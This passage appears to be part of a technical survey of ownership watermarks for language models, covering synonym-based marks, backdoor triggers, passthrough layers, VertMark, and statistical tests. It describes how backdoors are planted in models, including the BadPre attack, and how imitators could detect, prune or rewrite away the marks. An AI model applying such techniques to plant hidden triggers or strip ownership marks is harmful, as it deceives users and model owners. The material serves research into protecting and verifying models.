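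CATER avoids this by making the choice depend on grammar. Suppose a service uses "area" and "region" equally often, half the time after "the" and half the time after a word like "their". The firm could always write "region" after "the" and "area" after "their". Each word would still make up half of the total, but the choice within each context would now be fixed. To find such rules, He and colleagues minimise

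$$\mathbb{D}\left(\sum_{c} \hat{P}(w|c)P(c),\ \sum_{c} P(w|c)P(c)\right) - \frac{\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{c} \mathbb{D}\left(\hat{P}(w|c),\ P(w|c)\right),$$

where $P(w|c)$ is how often the word $w$ is chosen in context $c$ before marking, $\hat{P}(w|c)$ is the same after marking, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the difference. The first term keeps the overall word frequencies where they were. The second rewards large changes within each of the $|C|$ contexts, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

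To check a suspect service, the firm submits ordinary texts and looks at the $n$ places where the answers contain one of the paired words. If $k$ of them follow the secret rules, the p-value is

$$2 \cdot \min\left(\Pr(X \geq k),\ \Pr(X \leq k)\right),$$

where $X$ is the number that would follow the rules by chance. If 75 of 100 choices follow the rules and chance would give half, the p-value is about 0.0000006. If ordinary writers already follow the rules 60% of the time, it is about 0.002. The firm therefore needs a good estimate of normal usage, just as the owner of a label-based mark needs unmarked classifiers for comparison.

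On German-to-English translation, the imitation's p-value was below 10⁻⁷, while a model trained on unmarked text had a p-value above 0.1. The imitation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 30.8 instead of 31.1. The p-value for news summaries was also below 10⁻⁷. The mark worked only when more than half of the imitator's training data came from the marked service.

An imitator who knows the method could look for contexts in which only one of two synonyms ever occurs. The firm can make this harder by basing its rules on the parts of speech of several neighbouring words. With 36 parts of speech and three neighbouring positions, there are $36^3 = 46{,}656$ contexts. If the imitator has bought text with 10,000 uses of the paired words, at most 5,000 contexts can occur twice or more, so at least 41,656 occur once or never. Any context that occurs once looks like a fixed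 rule because it contains only one of the two words, so the real rules are hidden among thousands of accidental ones. But using more neighbours also weakens the firm's evidence, since p-values rose when He's group did this.

He and colleagues warn that a firm could misuse the test to sue innocent services, and suggest that judges require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. The test might not meet this standard for some of their own imitation models. When they tried three types of imitation model on each task, with larger pre-trained models as the victims, they reported the p-values only as below 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

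CATER changes the wording after the model has produced its answer, so it leaves no mark in the weights. It would not help the firm whose model the sentiment company has copied. But it shows that in 2022 researchers could test ownership with generated text, without a backdoor or a label.

### Counting answers

When a model outputs labels, the chi-square test can reveal a constant answer that the owner did not plan. It does not work the same way on free text. Suppose the owner sends 100 prompts to a chat service, each with and without the trigger, and no two of the 200 answers are identical. If the test treats every answer as a separate category, the statistic is 200 and the confidence about 53%, whatever the answers contain.

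The owner can avoid this by deciding beforehand what to count. CATER counts synonyms, so each word choice has two possible results, just as a film review is labelled positive or negative. The owner can also check whether a planned sentence is present. If a model answered all 100 triggered prompts with the same sentence, the pattern would be obvious without a statistical test.

Free text can even provide better evidence than a label, because an unmarked generator will almost never write a particular odd sentence by accident, while an unmarked classifier with two labels has a good chance of giving the planned one. In tests by Masrani and colleagues, a wrong key produced the planned label in 7.3% of texts on average for the mark that Gu's group designed for a single task. For a planned sentence in GPT-2, a text generator, the rate was 0.4%. The models and tasks differed, but a lower rate for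 free text is what one would expect.

A small set of labels is therefore convenient for the owner, but it is not necessary.

### One vector or many

Most representation-based marks change only the vector that a classifier head takes as input. Named entity recognition gives every token its own label, so these marks can fail on it, as POR did in the medical retest.

Shen and colleagues had already shown how to avoid this when they introduced POR in 2021. Their version for entity recognition moved the vectors of all tokens whenever a text contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the marked BERT model on CoNLL 2003, a set of news articles with labelled names. The trigger "cf" lowered its accuracy on names from 98.47% to 0%, and "tq" lowered it to 0.05%. The model mostly treated the names as ordinary words. Accuracy over all tokens fell only to 73.13%, since most words in a news article are not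 names. An owner would therefore need to submit texts with many names to see the reaction easily.

The owner must still choose which vectors to move before knowing what the customer will build. This problem also arises with classifiers, because some read the average of all token vectors instead of the CLS vector. Shen's group therefore trained one model to carry a mark for each kind, with "cf" moving the average and "tq" moving the CLS vector. On Amazon reviews, changing a label took an average of 1.41 insertions of "cf" or 1.68 of "tq".

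Multiple choice is harder, even though it has only a few possible answers. A trigger in the question affects every option's score alike, so the mark doesn't lead to a clear choice. The owner might do better to put the trigger in one option at a time. If the marked vector scores 0.8 and ordinary options score between −0.4 and 0.4, the service will choose whichever option contains the trigger. With a different head, the marked vector might score lowest, and the service would never choose that option. Either pattern would be easy to see over many questions.

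A text generator computes a new vector for each token it writes. If a trigger moved all these vectors to the same point, the generator would score the possible next tokens the same way at every step. It might then repeat one word, which an owner would notice at once. Producing a planned sentence is harder because each step needs a different vector. If a model got each of five tokens right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce the whole sentence only about 70% of the time.

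A generator's tokens are not independent, because each one depends on the tokens before it as well as on the input. Once the model has produced the beginning of a memorised sentence, the rest is much easier, so the main difficulty is probably getting it to start.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) argues that a universal trigger is hard to design because tasks such as classification, question answering and text generation differ in model structure, inputs and outputs. Its attack avoids this problem by aiming only to cause wrong answers. The attacker inserts a trigger into a training sentence, replaces the word that the model should predict with a random one, and continues pre-training on a mixture of altered and clean sentences. Random replacements worked better than antonyms. In tests on ten types of downstream task, the triggers reduced performance by up to 100%.

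This is enough for an attacker, but an owner needs an answer that an unmarked model is unlikely to give. The variety of tasks makes such an answer harder to plan.

### An output layer that the owner already knows

The customer's unknown classification head is an obstacle to proving ownership of BERT-style models. Gu and colleagues (2023) get around it by counting labels without needing to know what they mean. The obstacle is much smaller with generators.

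In one respect, marking a model for generation should be easier than marking one for classification, because the owner knows before release which outputs will be available. A generator's output layer has a row of weights $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary and scores each possible next token as $u_t \cdot v$, where $v$ is the current vector. Customers usually keep this layer when they fine-tune the model, so the owner can train the model to write a certain phrase and later look for that phrase. Someone who marks BERT for an unknown classifier can't do this because the classifier's labels don't exist yet.

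The advantage is clearest when a customer asks a generator for a label, as in BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the rows for "yes" and "no" are $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $(-0.5, -0.3)$, and the trigger produces the vector $(1, 1)$. The scores are 0.8 and −0.8, so the owner can expect "yes" rather than "no" before the customer trains anything. If the service uses "true" and "false" instead, the owner can calculate the expected answer from those rows.

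However, a known output layer doesn't protect a mark from fine-tuning, which also changes the layers that compute $v$. It doesn't guarantee that the owner can plant the phrase, either. Masrani and colleagues trained GPT-2 to respond to a key with "THIS MODEL IS WATERMARKED", using a backdoor method by Chen, Cheng and Huang. Although half of the training examples contained the key, the extraction rate was only 69.2%. They seem to have measured this before any fine-tuning for a customer's task. If so, the result shows that planting a sentence can be difficult, but it doesn't show how well the sentence would survive fine-tuning.

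The service may also prevent the owner from seeing the phrase. If the sentiment company built its service on a generator, its software might accept only "positive" or "negative" and discard everything else. The owner would then never see the planned sentence, but could still see a change in the labels. Masrani's group similarly object that marks relying on special phrases don't suit models that produce code, labels or numbers. So a label-based mark can still be useful for a generative model when the service returns only labels.

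### The models and datasets at hand

Computing requirements do not explain why these groups left out generative models, since the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and the BERT version that most of the groups used has 110 million. Li and colleagues cite limited computing resources as their reason for starting from published models rather than training their own, but they could have downloaded GPT-2 as easily as BERT.

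Some groups tested their backdoors on classification even when their model could generate text. Shen and colleagues planted theirs in BART, which can summarise and translate, and then fine-tuned it to classify Amazon reviews. Changing a label took an average of 1.03 insertions of the trigger "cf". The test shows that POR works on another type of model, but it doesn't show how the backdoor affects text that the model generates.

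Research groups reused each other's datasets. Shen's group took nine of their classification datasets from Kurita and colleagues, and Masrani's group took all seven of theirs from the 2022 paper by Gu and colleagues. Reusing datasets makes methods easier to compare, but it also restricts a new group that wants a fair comparison to classification. Research on imitating paid services developed similarly. According to He and colleagues, most earlier attacks dealt with classification, and researchers had only recently turned to text generation.

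Established datasets also existed for generation. He et al. used a 2014 translation dataset with 4.5 million training pairs and a large set of news articles with summaries. Researchers could have used the same data to test a backdoor mark in a translation model.

Most methods stopped at classification more out of habit than necessity. The owner doesn't know what head a customer will add to the model, but this is an obstacle mainly because researchers had chosen models like BERT, which need a new head for almost every task. Having to decide in advance which vectors the trigger should move is also a constraint, though Shen's group had overcome it for entity recognition by 2021. For free text, the harder problem is finding a response to the trigger that the owner can recognise whether a customer uses the model to translate, write code or return a single word.

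## Signals that do not need a label

If the firm's model generates text and the company has turned its copy into a translation service or a chatbot, there are no labels to count. Researchers have instead tried using preset text, output that turns into near-random tokens, and answers that stay the same when a word changes as signals.

### Planned text

Planned text can look quite normal. Xiang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Your NLG Models with Semantic and Robust Watermarks*, marked an English-to-German translation model by changing its choice of words. They built 100 phrases like "an important issue" and trained the model to translate each noun with its second choice of word instead of its first. The owner claims a suspect model if it translates at least 80% of the phrases with the planned wording.

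The marked translator gave the planned wording every time and a marked dialogue model did so 95% of the time, while the unmarked versions never did. But the planned word is deliberately one that the model did not prefer before marking, so the zero rate does not show that other unmarked models would avoid it. A competitor's translator might prefer that word anyway.

The mark also weakened when Xiang's group fine-tuned the translator on its original training data. With 20% of that data, 85% of the phrases kept their planned wording, but with 30% only 43% did. After fine-tuning on two other translation collections, the rates were 96% and 100%. The nouns came from the original training data, so fine-tuning on it probably taught the model their usual translations again.

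A whole sentence is easier to attribute to an owner than a choice of noun. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) trained a translator to output a fixed German sentence whenever the English text contained the name "Brunson". It learned this well only after they added training examples in which the name stood next to a random word. The translator then output the sentence 99.5% of the time when the name came first in the text, but only 28.5% when it came last and 53.3% in real tweets. Owners write their own test queries, so they can put the trigger first.

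For chat models, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses much longer triggers, because large generators hardly learned to link a few odd tokens such as "cf" to a chosen output. Each trigger is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, with an instruction to decode it, and the chosen answer is the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Ten such pairs and fifty ordinary instructions are enough, and training a model with 13 billion parameters takes less than a minute. The answer survived fine-tuning on the models tested. However, the version that an owner can check from text alone changes all the weights, which lowered benchmark scores unless the training was set up carefully.

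A company can easily filter out such strings. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, also found that a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning often reduced the success of fixed pairs to zero. Some newer marks are less conspicuous or appear elsewhere in the output:

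- Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EditMF*, store ownership bits as invented facts about authors, novels and protagonists, which they write into the model by editing its weights. A question about a novel does not look suspicious.
- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, have the model return a fixed attribution string when the system prompt contains a trigger. In a suspect service, the suspect usually writes the system prompt.
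- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoT*, train a reasoning model to add unnecessary checks to its working when a question contains "thgirypoc", which is "copyright" backwards. They report detection rates above 95% after fine-tuning. The owner has to see the reasoning, which a service can hide.

Gloaguen's group give up fixed answers altogether. They train the model to prefer certain tokens, which a secret key picks anew at each step, but only when it writes on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French. If the key marks a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as preferred and a share $\hat\gamma$ of the $n$ tokens in the answers are preferred ones, the test statistic is, apart from a small correction,

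$$Z = \frac{\hat\gamma - \gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}} .$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is one half and 52% of the tokens are preferred. With 1,000 tokens, $Z$ is about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a higher value in 10% of tests. With 10,000 tokens, $Z$ is 4, and the probability falls to about 0.003%. The owner can therefore make up for a weak mark by asking more questions in French. With 1,000 queries, the group detected the mark in all 25 ordinary deployment settings and under all five targeted attacks they tried. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell by one to three percentage points.

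All of these marks change the model. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and puts the trigger check in the service's software. If a query carries a valid authentication code, the software adds proof of ownership to the answer. This can expose a customer who resells access to the firm's service under another name. It does not help against a company that copies only the weights, because the copy does not include the software.

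### Layers that wait for a key

A planned sentence is useless as a signal in a service that writes code or returns numbers. Masrani and colleagues therefore train the model to make every token in the vocabulary equally likely when a prompt contains the secret key.

They insert new layers between the existing ones. For ordinary texts, each new layer should return the vector it receives, which is why they call it a passthrough layer. The training loss is

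$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \mathrm{MSE}(z_{i-1}, \tilde z_{i-1})\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{key}}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(z_L, \tfrac{1}{|V|}\mathbf{1}\right)\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token. $K$ lists the places with new layers, $z_{i-1}$ is the vector that enters the new layers at place $i$, and $\tilde z_{i-1}$ is the vector that leaves them. The last term applies to texts with the key. In that term, $z_L$ contains the model's scores for all $|V|$ tokens, and the loss pulls every score towards the same small number, because equal scores give all tokens the same probability.

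The group also insert random wrong keys into the ordinary texts so that the model learns to react to the correct key rather than to any odd string. In the BERT experiments, they train only the new layers, the last original layer and the output layer.

BERT does not produce next-token scores, so its target is a vector of 768 numbers that all equal 1/768. This vector has a length of only 0.036, so the scores from a customer's classifier head are close to the head's offsets. With head A from the earlier example and a vector of $(0.001, 0.001)$, the scores for "positive" and "negative" are about 0.101 and −0.001, which give nearly even probabilities of 53% and 47%.

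### Measuring disorder

The entropy of the next token is

$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \ln p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely, it is $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$, the maximum.

The owner chooses prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "The quick brown fox jumps". Suppose the model gives "over" a probability of 97% and three other words 1% each. The entropy is then

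$$-0.97 \ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17 .$$

If the key works perfectly, the entropy rises by about 10.7 nats to 10.8. If fine-tuning weakens the mark so that "over" keeps half of the probability and the other tokens share the rest, the entropy is still about 6.1. Masrani's group averages the entropy over all the tokens in an answer and calculates the share of prompts for which this average rises by at least a threshold.

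The threshold is the value that best separates the right key from wrong ones. The method uses the difference between the two entropies rather than their ratio because the difference can never exceed 10.8, while the ratio can become very large when the ordinary entropy is close to zero.

This works well if the service returns token probabilities. If it returns only text, Masrani and colleagues propose estimating the entropy from repeated samples with Laplace smoothing, which normally means adding one to the count of every possible token. With a large vocabulary, this hides the signal. Suppose the owner sends the same prompt 100 times. Without the key, the next token is always "over". With the key, it is different each time. After adding one to all 50,257 counts, the estimated entropies are almost equal, at 10.818 and 10.824. Without smoothing, they are 0 and 4.6, which are easy to tell apart.

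A person may be able to recognize the signal without the calculation. In the group's example, GPT-2 produces a jumble of words such as "and", "with" and "but" after the right key, while its text stays fluent after a wrong one. Common words dominate the jumble, so it is not a uniform draw from the vocabulary. Either the training had not reached its target or the group sampled only from the likelier tokens.

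### What the disorder costs

Masrani and colleagues added one, three or five layers to GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, a larger generator from Meta. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and SquadCompletion checks whether a continuation contains the right answer. Higher scores are better on both, and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while lower perplexity is better:

| Model | Added layers | Extraction, right key (%) | Extraction, wrong keys (%) | LAMBADA | BoolQ | SquadCompletion | WikiText perplexity |
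|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | – | – | 0.225 | 0.548 | 0.338 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 99.4 | 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.378 | 0.325 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.250 | 0.480 | 0.295 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.314 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-7B | None | – | – | 0.697 | – | 0.583 | 8.71 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 0.668 | – | 0.483 | 9.82 |
| Llama2-7B | 3 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 0.654 | – | 0.430 | 9.83 |
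| Llama2-7B | 5 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.654 | – | 0.439 | 9.88 |

The correct key works almost every time, and wrong keys rarely do. But the group understates the effect on performance by calling it minimal. Llama2-7B loses between a sixth and a quarter of its SquadCompletion score. With five added layers, GPT-2 falls to 0.135 on BoolQ, where guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 0.5, so it must often answer with something else. When the group trained all of GPT-2's weights to react to the key, without adding layers, its BoolQ score fell to 0.138, so the training may cause more of the loss than the new layers do.

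The extraction rates also seem to come from models that no customer has fine-tuned, since the group lists fine-tuning settings only for BERT. BERT's results after fine-tuning are good, but they come from classification.

### Pruning or removing the new layers

A company that has the weights may notice the added layers, and Masrani's group assume that it will. They tested the mark against fine-pruning, an attack also used on PLMmark, which deletes weakly responding neurons and retrains. They deleted half of the neurons in each new layer of the marked BERT classifiers and trained only these layers for one more epoch. On SST-2, the extraction rate stayed at 93.7% or above. On 20 Newsgroups, it fell from 91.1% to 49.4% with one added layer and from 99.1% to 86.4% with three layers in the best positions. The attack therefore removed nearly half of the mark from the one-layer model, while accuracy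 stayed at about 99%.

The company could also delete the new layers completely. The group did this to GPT-2 and then trained it on web text for another 100,000 steps:

| Layers removed | Extraction, right key (%) | Extraction, wrong keys (%) | LAMBADA | BoolQ | SquadCompletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 0.222 | 0.002 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 91.6 | 0.2 | 0.177 | 0.000 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 95.4 | 0.2 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

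The right key still works at a rate of 87.6%, but wrong keys now work almost as well. Because the model reacts to any key, the owner can no longer use the reaction to prove ownership. Except on BoolQ, the model performs about as well as the original GPT-2, so a company that does not need yes-or-no answers could accept it.

With three or five layers, the reaction stays specific to the key, probably because training also changed the output layer, which the company keeps. Removing the layers badly damages the model, which is why Masrani and colleagues recommend more layers as a defence. The rest of the model must have come to depend on these layers, because removing them would do no harm if they really passed ordinary vectors through unchanged.

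### A rare word with a common word's meaning

With VertMark, the method of Cheng and colleagues, the owner makes the model treat a rare token as a synonym of a common word from the model's field, for instance "Lodging" for "patient".

The owner first collects tokens that make up between 0.001% and 0.01% of the training text. A digital signature and a hash select the triggers from this list, much as in PLMmark. The owner then chooses eight common words that are likely to influence customers' tasks, and pairs each with a trigger. For a trigger $t$ and its partner $r$, the new word embedding is

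$$e_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lambda}\, e_r + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

with $\lambda = 1.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. If the partner's vector is $(0.9, -0.6)$, dividing by 1.5 gives $(0.6, -0.4)$, and adding noise of about 0.1 to each number might give $(0.71, -0.31)$. The owner overwrites eight vectors in this way, which takes about 11 seconds. Marking a model with seven billion parameters by training passthrough layers took Cheng's group about two days.

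Without scaling and noise, a company could find the triggers by looking for pairs of identical vectors. But this disguise may also have a weakness. Cheng and colleagues report an average distance of 2.9 between trigger and partner in the medical classifier. Adding 0.1 to each of a vector's 768 numbers would move it by $0.1 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 2.8$, so the disguise is mostly one constant shift. The shift does not harm BERT-style models because they subtract the average of a token's numbers before their first layer. But a company could average each token's numbers and look for tokens about 0.1 above the rest. The group judged that the triggers blend in from plots of a few tokens, and tested only attacks that change the whole embedding table.

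The trigger also loses its own meaning. This does not matter for a fragment like "cf", but VertMark's triggers are real words and abbreviations. One example the group gives is "CBC", which stands for "complete blood count" in medicine. If the hash picked it for a medical model, the model would misread some blood tests, so an owner should check the list of triggers before release.

### Testing for sameness

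For each of the eight common words, the owner writes ten texts that contain it and makes a second version with the trigger in its place. If the service returns labels, the owner also makes a third version with a control token. The control resembles the trigger but is not part of the mark, as "Residence" resembles "Lodging". The score is

$$\mathrm{WACC} = \frac{b-a}{b},$$

where $a$ is the number of texts whose label changes when the trigger replaces the common word, and $b$ is the number for which trigger and control give different labels.

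If the trigger changes 4 of 80 labels ($a = 4$) and the trigger and control disagree on 40 texts ($b = 40$), the score is $(40-4)/40 = 90\%$. In an unmarked model, "Lodging" and "Residence" should have similar effects, which keeps $b$ small and the score low. If a service ignores single words, both counts are zero, and Cheng's group set the score to zero as well. The score is unstable when the counts are small but not both zero. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, a single text produces a score of 100%, so an owner should report both counts.

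For generated text, the owner submits one version with the common word and one with the trigger, then compares the two answers. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the pair passes if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Cheng and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the difference in pass rate between the marked and unmarked models. They appear to choose the threshold and measure the pass rates on the same texts, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new texts.

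### How well the exchange works

After fine-tuning, the marked classifiers scored between 80.48% and 94.07% on seven tasks in medicine, finance and law. For unmarked classifiers, the false-positive rate was close to zero on four tasks and between 14.05% and 18.29% on the other three. The results for text generators, in per cent, were:

| Task | F1, unmarked | F1, marked | Pairs that pass, marked | Pairs that pass, unmarked |
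|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question answering | 53.46 | 53.35 | 85.00 | 5.00 |
| Medical document analysis | 76.09 | 75.53 | 93.30 | 21.80 |
| Financial question answering | 6.20 | 7.03 | 91.00 | 7.67 |
| Stock prediction | 54.96 | 54.91 | 93.00 | 12.67 |
| Legal question answering | 92.92 | 92.92 | 92.00 | 3.42 |
| Legal causal reasoning | 79.00 | 78.49 | 86.33 | 8.50 |

VertMark reduces performance far less than passthrough layers do, but unmarked models pass more often, because one word may make little difference to a long answer. On three other Qwen generators, 76.00% to 91.50% of pairs passed with the mark, and 13.60% to 21.90% passed without it.

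If 17 of 80 pairs pass in an unmarked model and 75 in a marked one, the owner can set a cut-off well away from both counts, so a 22% pass rate for single pairs does not mean that the owner would accuse 22% of innocent services. But, as in the EmbMarker tests, the comparison leaves out competitors' models, which might pass more often. The pass rate also depends on whose identity the triggers come from. When Cheng's group tested marked legal generators with triggers derived from other owners' identities, between 14.67% and 23.67% of pairs passed.

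VertMark's mark survived 8-bit quantisation, scoring above 80% in all six models tested. Merging weakened it more. For financial sentiment, the score fell from 93.51% to 55.03% while F1 stayed the same, though this was still above the zero scored by an unmarked model. In the medical distillation test, which the older marks failed, VertMark scored more than 70%, probably because its triggers are real words that occasionally occur in general text.

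Random variation in the answers is a particular problem for this signal, because two answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The medical generator normally gives the same answer to the same question. When Cheng and colleagues made it sample its words at random, the share of pairs that passed fell from 85% to between 60.5% and 65%.

### What the service reveals and what the suspect notices

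A company that suspects a mark can have a second model rewrite every answer. When Cheng's group did this with a Qwen model, VertMark's rates fell from 85% to 83% in medicine, from 92% to 85% in law and from 91% to 63% in finance. The rates for passthrough layers fell from 98% or more to between 6% and 38%. Rewriting turns disordered text back into sentences, but two answers with the same content usually still match afterwards.

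The signals also differ in how much access the owner needs:

| Signal | What the owner needs from the service | What the suspect can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual word choice | Text | Very little in queries or answers |
| Fixed answer to a secret prompt | Text that the service passes on unchanged | An odd prompt, an odd answer, or both |
| Preferred tokens in French | Text from up to about 1,000 answers | Many questions in French |
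| Redundant reasoning | Visible reasoning | A strange word, followed by unusually long working |
| Disorder | Token probabilities, or many samples of the same prompt | Extra layers in the weights and answers that make no sense |
| Sameness | Text or labels for pairs of queries | Pairs of queries that differ in one word, and shifted vectors in the weights |

The sentiment service returns only labels, so planned text and preferred tokens are no use against it. The firm could not measure entropy either, because a classifier that is 53% sure of "positive" returns "positive" every time, and repeated queries would give an estimate of zero. The firm would have to go back to counting labels.

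Sameness is the exception, because the firm can test for it by comparing labels. If the firm gave "Lodging" the meaning of "awful", the service should label both "The acting was awful" and "The acting was Lodging" negative. If the firm had chosen "patient" instead of "awful", swapping the two words would probably never change a film review's label, and the firm would learn nothing from the test. The firm therefore still has to guess which words will affect its customers' labels, even though it doesn't have to know what those labels are.
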